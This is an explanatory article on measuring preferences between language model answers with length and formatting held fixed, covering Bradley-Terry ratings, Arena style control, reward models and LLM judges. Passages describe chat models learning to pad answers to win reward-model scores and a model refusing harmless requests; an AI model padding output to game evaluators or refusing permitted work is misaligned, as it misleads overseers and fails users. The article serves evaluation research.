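# Measuring preferences for language model answers with length and formatting held fixed

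## What it means to compare answers with style held fixed

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often measure quality by having someone read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. People tend to prefer answers that are longer or have more formatting, and so do many automated evaluators. Since 2023, researchers have worked on methods that estimate what their preferences would be if the two answers matched in length and formatting. Public chatbot leaderboards and tests of the models that guide training use such methods.

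*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes several answers to the question "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" One answer, a single sentence of nineteen words, correctly explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, in which a system is in two states at once until someone observes it. Another is nearly eighty words long, with a header and four phrases in bold. It names Erwin Schrödinger and the year 1935 and describes the radioactive atom and the poison, but it wrongly presents the experiment as an illustration of quantum entanglement, a link between particles such that the state of one affects the state of the other.

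Suppose a hundred people compare a long and a short explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and sixty choose the long one. Some of the sixty may have known too little physics to judge the content and chosen by appearance. Others may have preferred the long answer because it explains how the cat comes to die, which the short one leaves out. The count combines the effects of content and presentation, because each vote records only which answer a person chose, not why.

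Length is the difficult part because extra words can be padding or the explanation itself. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference should be independent of length at all, because thorough answers are naturally longer and users sometimes ask for more detail.

### Markdown and battles

Most chatbots format their answers in markdown, which uses ordinary keyboard characters to mark up plain text. A line that starts with number signs becomes a header, a line that starts with a hyphen or a number becomes a list item, and a phrase between pairs of asterisks becomes bold. A chat website displays the formatted result, while an automated evaluator usually receives the raw characters. These marks are easy to count, and so is length. Researchers measure length in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads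 and writes. Countable properties like these are style features. Tone and confidence are also style in the everyday sense, but they are much harder to count.

The best-known source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a free website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle.

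In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ask users to choose the better of two answers instead of marking each out of ten. They could not expect so many users to mark by the same standard, and choosing between two answers needs no shared scale. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations out of the vote, but style can still affect it because voters see the writing.

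### From votes to ratings

A pile of battles is not yet a ranking. Models meet different opponents, and some pairs meet far more often than others, so a model that mostly faced weak opponents would have a flattering win percentage. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives every contestant one number, its strength, and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines the odds. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

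P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When the strengths are equal, the probability is one half. The further a is ahead of b, the closer the probability gets to one, though it never reaches it. This is a logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and its only inputs are the identities of the two models.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues also weight each battle by the inverse of how often the site showed that pair, so that frequent pairings do not dominate the result. The usual convention is to count a tie as half a win for each side. The "both are bad" votes have no obvious place in the formula, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena votes, leaves them out.

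The formula uses only the differences between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every prediction the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues fix it by setting one model's strength to zero.

Leaderboards usually print strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, the Elo scale, on which 400 points stand for tenfold odds of winning. The Arena code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces has a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1000. A strength on this scale is a rating, and the formula becomes

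P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Say A stands at 1100 and B at 1000. The gap of 100 is a quarter of 400, and ten to the power of one quarter is about 1.78, so the odds are 1.78 to 1 in A's favour. Dividing 1.78 by 2.78 gives 0.64. A lead of 100 points therefore means about a 64% chance of winning a battle. A lead of 10 points means 51.4%, which is close to a coin toss, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

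The same arithmetic applies to pairs that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win about 76% of the time.

Arena originally used the Elo method from chess, which updates two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. But most language models on the site are fixed versions, and LMSYS had the complete record of battles, so the calculation could ignore the order of the battles. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December post, announced the switch to Bradley-Terry, citing steadier ratings and more accurate confidence intervals. Many people still call the ratings Elo scores.

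A single strength per model doesn't show why voters prefer one model to another, though. Suppose two models are right equally often, but one is wordier, and voters pick the wordier answer 64% of the time. The wordier model gets a 100-point lead, which looks the same in the ranking as a lead earned by being right more often.

### Reward models and LLM judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and a great deal of judging now falls to software.

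A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on preference pairs, in which an annotator chose one answer and rejected the other, and the training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats this second use as less straightforward than the first. One difference is that Arena had around 8,000 votes per model by January 2024, whereas nearly every answer in a reward model's training data appears in only one or two comparisons.

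Developers use a reward model's scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, or to train a chat model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the chat model until its answers score highly. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) describes how a bias towards length reaches the chat model: annotators often choose the more detailed answer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the chat model then learns to write long answers whether or not the length helps the reader.

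An LLM judge needs no special training. Someone prompts an existing language model with a question and two answers and asks which is better, usually allowing a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied this as a cheap substitute for human votes, and automatic benchmarks now rely on it heavily. If the judge favours long or heavily formatted answers, a developer can raise a model's benchmark score by making it write more, without improving its knowledge.

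Not all judges have this leaning today. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some model families favour padded answers, while Claude, Anthropic's model, slightly favours shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little preference for length in any of 21 judges, but it used only one set of questions and one prompt, and it cautions against generalising the result. Because judges differ, anyone who uses one has to test that particular judge.

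### Adjusting old votes, or rewriting the answers

One family of methods works on existing judgments. The analyst adds a term to the Bradley-Terry regression for the difference in length between the two answers, and perhaps terms for differences in the number of headers, list items and bold phrases. The regression then estimates how strongly differences in style are associated with winning, and how strong each model is when answers are equal in style. On leaderboards this is called style control. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) frame the underlying question as a counterfactual, asking what the preference would be if both outputs had the same length.

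The method is attractive because it uses existing votes on real prompts and covers every model on the leaderboard. In principle it can show how models would rank in battles between answers with evenly matched presentation, but it cannot establish on its own that style caused the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced style control to the Arena leaderboard, describes the analysis as observational and gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of the problem. Such reasoning makes an answer longer and may well make it better. The regression has a term for length but none for careful reasoning, so it can attribute some of the reasoning's effect on votes to length.

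In the other family of methods, a researcher has a language model rewrite an answer in another style and checks whether the evaluator's verdict changes. Liu and colleagues do this with a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each in a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with markdown. Because the researcher knows which answer is correct, they can check whether the verdict is right, which they can't do with Arena votes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how a reward model should perform on this test. If its scores depend on content, it should do well whichever style each answer has. If they depend on length or markdown, it should do well when the correct answer has more of that feature and badly when the incorrect one does.

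Because this is an experiment, it supports causal claims that a regression on existing votes does not. But it mostly tests the evaluator. For example, finding that a reward model overrates bold text does not show which of two chatbots gives better answers.

The comparison also depends on the rewriting leaving the content unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, strip the markdown from the detailed correct answer without altering the content, then summarise the result to get the short one. In the example they print, about Schrödinger's cat, the markdown version explains the sealed box, the Geiger counter and the poison, but the plain-text version leaves out all three. An evaluator that preferred the markdown version could have been responding to the bold type or to the better explanation, so the comparison still doesn't separate style from content.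 The strictest form of the method uses rewrite pairs, which are two versions of one answer meant to differ only in a single style feature.

### From length bias to adjusted leaderboards

Researchers noticed the bias towards longer answers soon after they began ranking chatbots by preference. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues described "verbosity bias" in LLM judges and devised an early same-content test for it. They took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original list. A judge failed if it called the padded answer better, and all three judges they tested failed at least some of the time.

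A month later Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers of about 100 or 50 words, some with deliberate errors, and showed them to crowd workers, experts and two LLM judges. All of them tended to prefer the longer answers. As a judge, GPT-4 rated long answers with several small factual errors above short correct ones. Wu and Aji point out that the instructions asked judges to consider "level of detail" among other things, so the preference for longer answers came partly from following the instructions.

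Researchers also examined reward models for this that October. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that gains in reward during RLHF came largely from longer outputs. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reported a strong correlation between score and length in a reward model trained on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that in their setting GPT-4 favored long answers more than people did.

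In April 2024, Dubois and colleagues released a length correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. In August, LMSYS cited that work and applied the same idea to human votes on Chatbot Arena, controlling for counts of markdown elements as well as length. Several well-known models changed rank. In October, RM-Bench took its style features from the Arena design.

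Arena has since used the technique to adjust for other biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat in May 2026, and found two biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry regression.

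## Choosing which features count as style

Before fitting a statistical model, an analyst has to decide which properties of an answer to hold fixed, and the choice depends on what the analyst wants to find out. Few people would object to correcting for which side of the screen an answer appeared on, because the side has nothing to do with the writing. But length and formatting are part of what the language model wrote and sometimes make the answer better, so correcting for them can remove real differences in quality.

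### Three different questions

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Model A answers with a bulleted list that gives one time for a soft yolk, another for a hard one, and an extra minute for an egg from the fridge. Model B answers "Seven minutes."

The raw ranking measures which answers people prefer as delivered. It may be all that a company choosing a chatbot needs, since its customers will see the formatting too.

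One can also ask which answer people would prefer if both had the same style. Style control aims at this question.

One can also ask how much style alone changes readers' choices, for example how often they choose a bulleted text over the same text in a plain paragraph. Answering this requires a rewriting experiment.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) show how much controlling for style can change a model's score. Their benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, uses an LLM judge to compare each model with a fixed baseline on 500 difficult prompts. They ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with several different style instructions and computed its score (roughly, its win rate in percent) with and without style control.

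| Instruction to the model | Average tokens | Bold phrases per 100 tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 0.7 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 1.0 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 1.8 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 0.7 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Never use markdown | 522 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking the model for detail raised its score by nine points, and style control removed the whole gain. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the adjusted score by making a model write more. That is desirable if the extra detail was padding, but if some of it was useful, the adjustment also removed credit for better answers.

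In the markdown row, the model used far more bold text at almost exactly the same length and scored about the same as before, yet its adjusted score is seven points lower than without the instruction. Two explanations fit these scores. The extra markdown may not have raised the score, so the adjustment deducted for an advantage that didn't exist. Or the instruction may have made the content worse, and the markdown offset the resulting loss in score.

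### Confounders and mediators

A confounder influences both of the things whose relation a researcher wants to measure. If the researcher wants to know whether length affects votes, completeness is a confounder. Covering hard yolks and cold eggs makes the answer about eggs both longer and better, so longer answers would tend to win even if no voter cared about length. Adjusting for completeness would solve this problem, but nobody has a simple way to measure it.

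A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know which model wins more votes, as on a leaderboard. Model A covers more cases, which makes its answers longer, and some voters assume the longer answer is more thorough. Length is then a mediator between the model and the vote. Adjusting for length removes the part of A's advantage that comes from looking thorough, but it can also remove some of the credit for the extra cases, which the person who asked the question may well have needed.

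*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena that the French government runs. It adjusts for formatting alone first and adds length in a separate step, because controlling for length can remove differences in quality along with bias.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in the post *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which treats length as a confounder. They concede that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". When two models answer the same prompt, the difference in length comes from the models, so length looks much more like a mediator. Calling it a confounder amounts to deciding that a leaderboard should give a model no credit for the length of its answers.

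The post itself gives step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, as a counterexample. Suppose a user asks how many handshakes there are if twelve people each shake hands once with everyone else. Model A writes that each person shakes eleven hands, which makes 132, but that this total counts every handshake twice, so the answer is 66. Model B writes only "72". Model A wins, and its answer is also several times longer.

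Two answers can be made equally long in different ways, and the choice can affect which one wins. If B's answer were padded with a paragraph on the history of the handshake, it would still lose. If B had to write out its working, it might reach the correct answer, 66. If A's working were cut, A might get the answer wrong. The regression estimates one average effect of length from battles in which the extra words were sometimes working and sometimes padding.

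### Formatting as help or as decoration

The best argument for counting formatting as part of quality is that it helps readers find things. Someone following an eight-step repair would rather have numbered steps than one long paragraph. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which covered 103 studies and 12,201 participants. On average, headings, emphasis and similar cues, which educational psychologists call signalling, helped people remember and apply what they learned, and people reported less mental effort. Those participants were studying teaching material, though, while an Arena voter is choosing between two answers, so the finding may not carry over in full.

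If better models also organise their answers better, style control underrates them. But bold type is easy to add, and if it wins votes on a leaderboard, developers have a reason to use more of it.

There is also some evidence that voters favour answers that look well sourced, even when the citations are irrelevant. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web and cite their sources. For about 800 conversations, they used language models to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley-Terry regression. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so both were associated with winning to almost the same degree. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

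Citations, like headings, are meant to help readers find something. The voters in Miroyan and colleagues' study seem to have favoured citations whether or not they did this. The paper stresses that its analysis is correlational, and voters who didn't open the links couldn't tell which citations were useful. Still, voters probably also favour bold phrases whether or not they help the reader.

The case for holding formatting fixed seems stronger than the case for holding length fixed, because an editor can usually remove the markdown from an answer without losing content but can't be sure of that when cutting half the words. Even so, a long set of instructions will be worse without its markdown. A count of list items also doesn't distinguish a numbered list that is useful for a sequence of steps from one that merely decorates three loosely related remarks.

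### Counting the features

Li and colleagues chose four features for the Arena leaderboard: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The method also allows other features. Later analyses have added emoji and vocabulary variety, and Arena has tried controlling for sentiment.

Programs find markdown with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. For headers, Zilinskas and colleagues list `^#{1,6}\s`, which matches one to six number signs at the start of a line, followed by a space. For bold, they list `\*\*[^*]+\*\*`, which matches two asterisks, text containing no asterisks, and two more asterisks. For lists, they look for a hyphen, an asterisk, a plus sign or a number with a full stop, followed by a space.

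The analyst then has to choose between counts and densities. A 1,000-token answer with ten bold phrases has five times the bold count of a 200-token answer with two, but both have the same density of one phrase per 100 tokens. The Arena leaderboard uses counts, while Arena-Hard-Auto uses densities for the three markdown features. Counts rise with length, which makes it harder to separate the effect of bold from the effect of length in a regression. But ten bold phrases on a page are more noticeable than two, so the count may be closer to what a voter responds to.

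Next comes the comparison between the two answers. The obvious choice is to subtract one length from the other, but twenty tokens hardly matter between two long answers and matter a lot between two short ones. Arena therefore uses the relative difference:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the difference in length divided by the combined length is −20/1,020, or about −0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is −20/60, or about −0.33. The result always lies between −1 and 1, and an answer twice as long as the other gets about 0.33, whether the lengths are 40 and 20 tokens or 2,000 and 1,000.

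The formula works less well for markdown, where many counts are zero. One header against none gives 1, the highest possible value, and so does twenty against none. If neither answer has a header, the formula divides zero by zero, so the analyst has to fill in a value, and zero is the sensible choice.

AlpacaEval, the automatic benchmark with a length correction, starts from the raw difference in length. It divides this by the standard deviation of such differences and applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. If the standard deviation were 200 tokens, both pairs above would come out at about −0.10, and leads of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens would both come out at almost exactly 1. Zilinskas and colleagues also start from raw differences, but in their larger models they cap the most extreme 1% at each end so that a few unusual battles don't dominate the estimates.

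The last step is to standardise, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If relative length differences averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 0.3, then −0.33 would become −1.1 and −0.02 would become −0.07. Standardising does not change the ranking, because the fitted coefficient changes to match. It lets the analyst compare coefficients within a study, since each one now describes a difference of one standard deviation. Coefficients from different studies may still not be comparable. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that theirs cannot be compared with Arena's, because one standard deviation of a raw difference is not the same as one standard deviation of a relative difference.

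### How the counts go wrong

A pattern matches characters regardless of what they mean, so it can mistake code for formatting. In Python, `a**2 + b**2` means a squared plus b squared, but `**2 + b**` also fits the pattern for bold. A Python comment begins with a number sign and usually a space, as a header does. In Java, the lines of a long comment often begin with an asterisk, like list items. Unless the analyst removes code before counting, a model that comments its code thoroughly will appear to use many headers and lists. Arena had a related problem with its prompts. According to its changelog, it tightened the rule for its Coding category in October 2025 to remove prompts that resembled code but were unrelated to coding, including ones with markdown.

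Hidden reasoning can produce much larger errors. Many models now write long reasoning before the answer, and chat websites often hide it. Some datasets store the reasoning in a separate field, while others leave it in the same text as the answer, between two markers. Suppose two models each show the voter 300 tokens, but one also wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The true relative difference in length is zero. If the reasoning is counted, the difference becomes 3,000 divided by 3,600, or 0.83, and style control lowers the model's score for text that the voter may never have seen.

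Zilinskas and colleagues delete everything between the two markers, and where one marker is missing, they keep only the text before the other. They can't rule out that unmarked reasoning remains. They take length from the dataset's token totals, not the cleaned text, so the cleaning corrects the markdown counts but would not correct the lengths if those totals include reasoning.

The count also has to leave out any text that came after the vote, since it can't have affected the voter's choice. In 15,357 of the 137,293 French battles, about one in nine, the conversation continued after the vote that the study used, and Zilinskas and colleagues exclude those later turns.

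Refusals can distort the length coefficient even when every feature is counted correctly. Suppose one model declines a harmless request in 30 tokens and the other fulfils it in 400. The voter picks the second because it did what they asked, but the regression records only that a short answer lost to a long one. Enough battles like this push the length coefficient up. The adjustment then takes too many rating points from models that write long answers, and it wrongly attributes some of the losses of a model that refuses too often to the shortness of its answers. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible extra feature, but don't include it among their four. The French analysis doesn't adjust for refusals either, and lists them among its limitations.

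### Arena's search ranking

In August 2025 Arena launched a leaderboard for models that search the web. Later that month it announced that the leaderboard would show the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default, without style control. Arena said that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and that it wanted to study them first. It published no figures with the announcement.

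The data that Miroyan and colleagues had published in June suggest what the differences might be, though Arena did not cite them as its reason. The coefficient on length was 0.334 across all prompts but 0.156 for factual lookups, which made up about a fifth of the prompts. Exponentiating these coefficients gives 40% and 17% higher odds of winning for each unit of the normalised length difference. Someone looking up a shop's closing time needs only a short answer. A single length term for all search prompts would therefore overcorrect for length on lookups.

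Citations are the other complication, because Arena's four features leave them out. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. If longer search answers also have more citations, a length term will absorb part of that effect. Adding citation count as a fifth feature would fix this, but it would also deny models credit for supporting their claims. LMArena's *Search Arena*, an early post about the search votes, treats citations as helping people evaluate an answer and notes that longer answers feel more thorough, especially on complex topics.

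In one experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered a model with web search in the ordinary text arena against the same model without it, and switched off inline citations to keep them from biasing the votes. Of 544 battles, the search version won 143, the plain version won 156, and 245 were ties. The difference in wins was not significant. Hiding a feature from voters avoids having to estimate its effect afterwards, but here it also removed the links for anyone who would have used them to check a claim.

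The decision on the search ranking appears to stand, since the changelog has no entry reversing it as of 26 October 2026. The default ranking is no longer entirely unadjusted, though, because the May 2026 corrections for screen side and shared company also apply to search. Arena's public leaderboard dataset includes the search ranking both with and without style control, so readers can compare the two.

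## Fitting a ranking that adjusts for style

After measuring each style feature in each battle, the analyst fits a single logistic regression to produce the ranking. The regression uses a table with one row per battle, one column per model and one column per style feature, and it estimates a strength for each model and a coefficient for each feature.

### The battle matrix

LMSYS built the table in this way for the Arena leaderboard. In each row, the model on the left of the screen gets +1, the model on the right gets −1, and every other model gets 0. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. Here are four invented battles among three models, with one style column for the standardised difference in length:

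| Battle | A | B | C | Length difference, left minus right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |

In battle 1, A was on the left, gave the shorter answer, and lost. Battle 3 was a tie, so its outcome is 0.5.

Each column has a coefficient. Multiplying the entries in a row by their coefficients and adding up gives the log-odds that the left answer wins. With Arena's four style features, that is

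log-odds = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the style coefficient for that feature. Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The predicted probability that the left answer wins is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

### Fitting everything at once

The fit looks for the coefficients that make the predictions match the votes as closely as possible. For a battle with outcome y, the loss is

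−[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

If the prediction was 54% for the left answer, the loss is 0.62 when that answer wins and 0.78 when it loses. A confident mistake gives a much larger loss, such as 3.0 when the prediction was 95% for the losing answer. The software adjusts all the strengths and style coefficients together until the average loss is as small as possible.

Estimating model strength and style effects together matters because better models may also write longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point. Visitors compared the models in blind battles, and the researchers fitted the votes by Arena's method. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, which on its own would suggest an advantage of 164 points. In the joint fit, one standard deviation of extra length added only 29 points. Differences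 in model strength and formatting accounted for much of the rest.

To turn strengths into ratings, Huang and colleagues set the average model to 1000 and use the scale on which 400 points mean tenfold odds:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × (β − average β)

Multiplying a style coefficient by 400 / ln 10 (about 173.7) gives the number of rating points associated with one standard deviation of that feature.

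A change in a single model's rating after style control means little, because the zero point is arbitrary in both fits. In the first round of votes in RSI Arena, the reference model, which NVIDIA trained itself, went from 1182 to 1094, and the best agent-trained model went from 1161 to 1095. If the researchers had fixed NVIDIA's model at 1000 in both fits, its rating would not have changed. The gap between the two models doesn't depend on the zero point. The agent-trained model went from 21 points behind to 1 point ahead.

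### A worked example

Take an invented pair of models. B beats A 60% of the time, so its odds are 1.5 to 1, the log-odds are 0.405 and its lead is 70 points. Suppose that in every battle B's answer is longer by exactly one standard deviation. In 2024 LMSYS published a length coefficient of 0.249 for Arena, which is worth about 43 points. Subtracting gives

0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156

This is about 27 points, so the fitted model predicts that B would win 54% of battles instead of 60% if the two models' answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues get the adjusted score in length-controlled AlpacaEval the same way, by fitting a regression and computing its prediction for a length difference of zero.

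The length coefficient in the example has to come from the rest of the leaderboard. B's answer is always longer than A's by the same amount, so we can't tell from their battles alone how much of the 70-point gap is due to strength and how much to length. B could be 70 points stronger than A with length worth nothing, equally strong with length worth 70, or 30 points weaker with length worth 100.

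### Where the length coefficient comes from

Statisticians say that a coefficient is not identified when different values of it fit the data equally well. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if each of them has one fixed style. Suppose every model m always writes answers of s_m tokens, and the style column holds the raw difference in length. Then

β_A − β_B + γ(s_A − s_B) = (β_A + γs_A) − (β_B + γs_B)

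The votes determine only the differences between the sums in brackets. An analyst could raise γ, lower the strength of every wordy model to match, and get exactly the same predictions. The length column is then a combination of the model columns and adds no information.

The length coefficient can be estimated because each model's answers vary in length. In some battles B's answer is three times as long as A's, in others the two are about equal, and occasionally A's is longer. If B wins more often when its answer is longer relative to A's, the length coefficient is positive. The regression then applies this coefficient to the average difference in length between the models.

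This step assumes that length is the only reason a model's longer answers might be better than its shorter ones. But a model may well give longer answers on subjects it handles better. The length coefficient then includes some of the effect of that competence, and the adjustment subtracts too many points from models that always give long answers.

The clearest evidence of style's effect would come from battles between two answers from the same model. The model's column would get +1 and −1, which cancel to zero, so only the style columns could explain the vote. Such battles occurred very rarely on Arena, when the site briefly served one model through two connections, and Arena has filtered them out since October 2025. There would have been too few to estimate much, and even in these battles, the longer answer could be longer because it was better.

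A second difficulty is that two models may rarely write answers of similar length. In RSI Arena, the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained a model whose median answer in the first round was 61 tokens. Style control raised the model's rating by 91 points, but it still came last, 207 points behind NVIDIA's model. The agent then retrained it using the votes as feedback, and its median answer grew to 508 tokens. In the second round, again with style control, it was only 35 points behind.

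If the first adjustment had fully corrected for the short answers, longer answers alone should not have helped so much. The short answers may have left out things people needed, in which case the low rating was fair. The adjustment may also have been too small for answers that short, or the retraining may have improved the model in other ways.

The software usually returns a coefficient even when the votes can't determine one. One reason is that Arena's relative differences in length don't add up across models. If three models always write 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the relative difference is 0.33 between each neighbouring pair but 0.60 between the first and last, slightly less than the sum of 0.67. The length column is therefore not an exact linear combination of the model columns, and the regression can produce an estimate from that small mismatch alone.

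Another reason is the penalty that many fits add to the loss. Huang and colleagues add a quarter of the sum of all squared coefficients, which pulls each estimate slightly towards zero. Without a penalty, a model that won every battle would get an infinite strength. But when many solutions fit the votes equally well, the penalty alone determines which one is reported, and the output doesn't show this.

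### Arena's published coefficients

LMSYS fitted the 2024 votes three times, with different sets of style features. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) reported a fourth set of coefficients for Arena, from a fit that also included emoji counts and tone.

| Feature | All four, 2024 | Markdown only, 2024 | Length only, 2024 | With emoji and tone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
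| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 0.238 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 0.029 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 0.014 |

Between two equally strong models, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. In the fit with all four features, an advantage of one standard deviation adds about 5 points for list items, 4 for headers and 3 for bold phrases. The length coefficient hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although the site added new models during that time.

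For the tone terms, Chen and colleagues had a Gemini model sort each chatbot's side of the conversation into one of five classes. The coefficients range from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, with neutral at −0.026. If each side gets exactly one label, any four of the five columns determine the fifth, so the individual coefficients depend on the choice of zero, as model strengths do. The emoji coefficient was −0.004, less than one rating point.

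### Features that share one signal

The list coefficient was 0.111 when the regression contained only markdown features and 0.031 when it also included length. Longer answers have room for more lists, so in a regression without length, the list count is partly a proxy for length. Adding the markdown features barely changes the length coefficient. On these votes, length predicts the outcome better than the markdown counts do, and most of the counts' predictive power overlaps with that of length. The French analysis of Compar:IA votes found similar shrinkage.

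None of this establishes that voters care little about lists. When two features rise and fall together, the votes contain little evidence about either one alone, and the division between them can change a good deal from one sample to the next. The two rounds of RSI Arena, with 795 and 1,096 votes in the fits, are a good example:

| Feature | First round (95% interval) | Second round (95% interval) |
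|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.394 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.294 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.222 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | −0.007 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.117 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold phrases | 0.223 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.007 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

Someone who saw only the first round might conclude that bold type wins votes and length perhaps doesn't. The second round suggests the opposite. Yet the four coefficients add up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second. An answer one standard deviation ahead on everything therefore had nearly the same advantage both times, around 120 points. (The comparison is rough, because the standard deviations may differ between the rounds.)

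The combined adjustment can be fairly reliable even when the separate coefficients aren't. A model whose answers are high on all the style features will lose about the same number of points however the fit splits the effect among the coefficients. The adjustment is less reliable for a model with long answers and no formatting, because it depends on the length coefficient alone.

### One coefficient for every battle

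The regression uses a single length coefficient for all voters, models and tasks. In the Search Arena votes, the coefficient was much smaller for factual lookups than for prompts overall, so the assumption of a uniform effect can fail badly. Suppose the true coefficient were 0.4 for requests for an explanation and 0.1 for lookups, with equal numbers of each. The fitted coefficient would be near 0.25, and the adjustment would subtract 43 points on both kinds of prompt from a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer. It should subtract 69 on explanations and 17 on lookups. These errors roughly cancel in an overall ranking but not in a ranking for either task.

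The simple remedy is to fit each category separately, though each fit then uses fewer votes. An analyst can also give each model its own length coefficient, as length-controlled AlpacaEval does, but this requires many battles per model.

The style terms are additive, so each one contributes to the log-odds in the same way whatever the other features are. Ten bullet points therefore help a 60-word answer as much as a 600-word one, provided the opposing answers have the same number of bullet points. An interaction term, such as length multiplied by list items, would let the effect of list items vary with length, but Arena's published formula has none.

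The model treats each feature's effect on the log-odds as linear. One can check this by sorting battles by the difference in length and comparing the predicted share of wins with the actual share. Huang and colleagues publish the actual shares. The longer answer won 57% of votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. With a linear effect, the predicted share at equal lengths is 50% unless the longer answers also came from stronger models, so 57% looks a little high for such a small difference. However, each group has only 88 to 220 votes, so this could be chance.

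### Ties and uneven sampling

Counting a tie as half a win narrows the estimated gap between two models. If A wins 60 battles, loses 30 and ties 10, its win rate is 65%, which corresponds to a lead of 108 points. Leaving out the ties raises the win rate to 67% and the lead to 120 points. Style coefficients shrink in the same way, since a tie between a long and a short answer counts as evidence that length made no difference.

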